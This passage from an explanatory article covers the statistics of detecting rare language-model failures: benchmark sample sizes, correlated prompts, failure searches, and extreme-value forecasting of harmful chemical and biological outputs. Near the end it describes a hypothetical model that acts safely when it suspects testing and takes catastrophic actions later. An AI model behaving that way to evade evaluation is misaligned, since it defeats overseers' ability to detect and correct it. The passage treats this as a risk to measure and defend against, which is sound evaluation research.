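| Higher failure rate p | Factor by which 520 clean trials lower the odds | Clean trials needed to lower them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 | 914 |
| 0.1% | 1.3 | 9,203 |
| 0.01% | 1.03 | 92,096 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains 520 requests. A clean result on it is strong evidence against a failure rate p of 1% but almost no evidence against one of 0.01%. Even with 100,000 trials, a clean result can't halve the odds if p is below about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common failures but far too small for rare ones.

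These figures assume roughly independent trials. If 520 prompts consist of 52 templates with ten variants each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the set gives only as much information as about 274 independent prompts. The result, like an average score, applies only to the distribution the prompts came from.

Searching for failures can be much more informative than running random trials. Suppose a search would find a failure 90% of the time in a model with a certain weakness and 10% of the time in a model without it. One unsuccessful search then divides the odds that the model has the weakness by nine. Kaur calculates that the same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at p = 0.1%. This is a good reason to look for difficult equations instead of drawing more typical ones. But the evaluator has to measure the 90% on a reference model known to have the weakness,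 and an entire search counts as one trial, however many prompts it uses.

### Forecasting rare failures from their probabilities

A test without failures may still contain near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these to predict failures in a much larger set of queries. For each query, they estimated the probability that the model's output shows an unwanted behaviour. That probability may be one in a billion for one query and one in a thousand for another, even if neither produces the behaviour in a single run.

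Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assumed that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = K × n^(−c)

and fitted K and c to the ten highest-scoring queries in the test. The form comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples. Suppose Q is one in a million for n = 100 and one in 10,000 for n = 1,000. The number of zeros has fallen from six to four, a factor of two thirds. Under the assumption, it falls by the same factor with every tenfold increase in n, so the forecast is 0.2% for n = 10,000 and 1.7% for n = 100,000.

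They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to try to predict the highest probability among up to 90,000. The models were from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal curve fitted to all the test queries. That is a considerable improvement, because underestimates are the more dangerous error.

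An evaluator could apply the method to wrong answers and use 1,000 of 100,000 equations to forecast the failure rate on the hardest one. The main difficulty would be measuring the probabilities. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. A model that reasons before answering can reach a wrong answer in many ways, so the evaluator would need to run the model many times on each equation.

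### When the hardest cases are of a different kind

The forecast assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that the ten highest-scoring queries already belong to the extreme tail. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small for the second assumption to hold, and they did not study changes in the distribution.

Suppose a model's failure rate rises smoothly with the length of an equation, but the model also always fails on a rare notation that appears in one equation in 100,000. A test of 1,000 equations has only a 1% chance of including the notation. In the other 99% of cases, the ten highest failure rates come from long equations, and the fitted curve reflects only the effect of length. A set of 100,000 equations has a 63% chance of including the notation, and if it does, the failure rate forecast for its hardest equation will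 be far too low. Running the same 1,000 equations more times would not correct the forecast, because none of them contains the notation.

A model that behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested would produce the same problem on purpose. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a model that avoids catastrophic actions during training and takes them later. Such a model might mistake a test for real use so rarely that billions of samples would not reveal the behavior. The paper therefore aims to estimate the probability of failure from the model's internal workings, without finding an input that causes a failure.

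In their example, a catastrophic action requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active on one input in 100, the estimated probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Multiplying assumes independence, as the power formula for batches does, and the result could be wrong by many orders of magnitude if the features tend to occur together. The researchers had also tested such methods in experiments and found that they did no better than methods based on importance sampling, which draws extra inputs from regions where failures seem likely and corrects the estimate for the oversampling.
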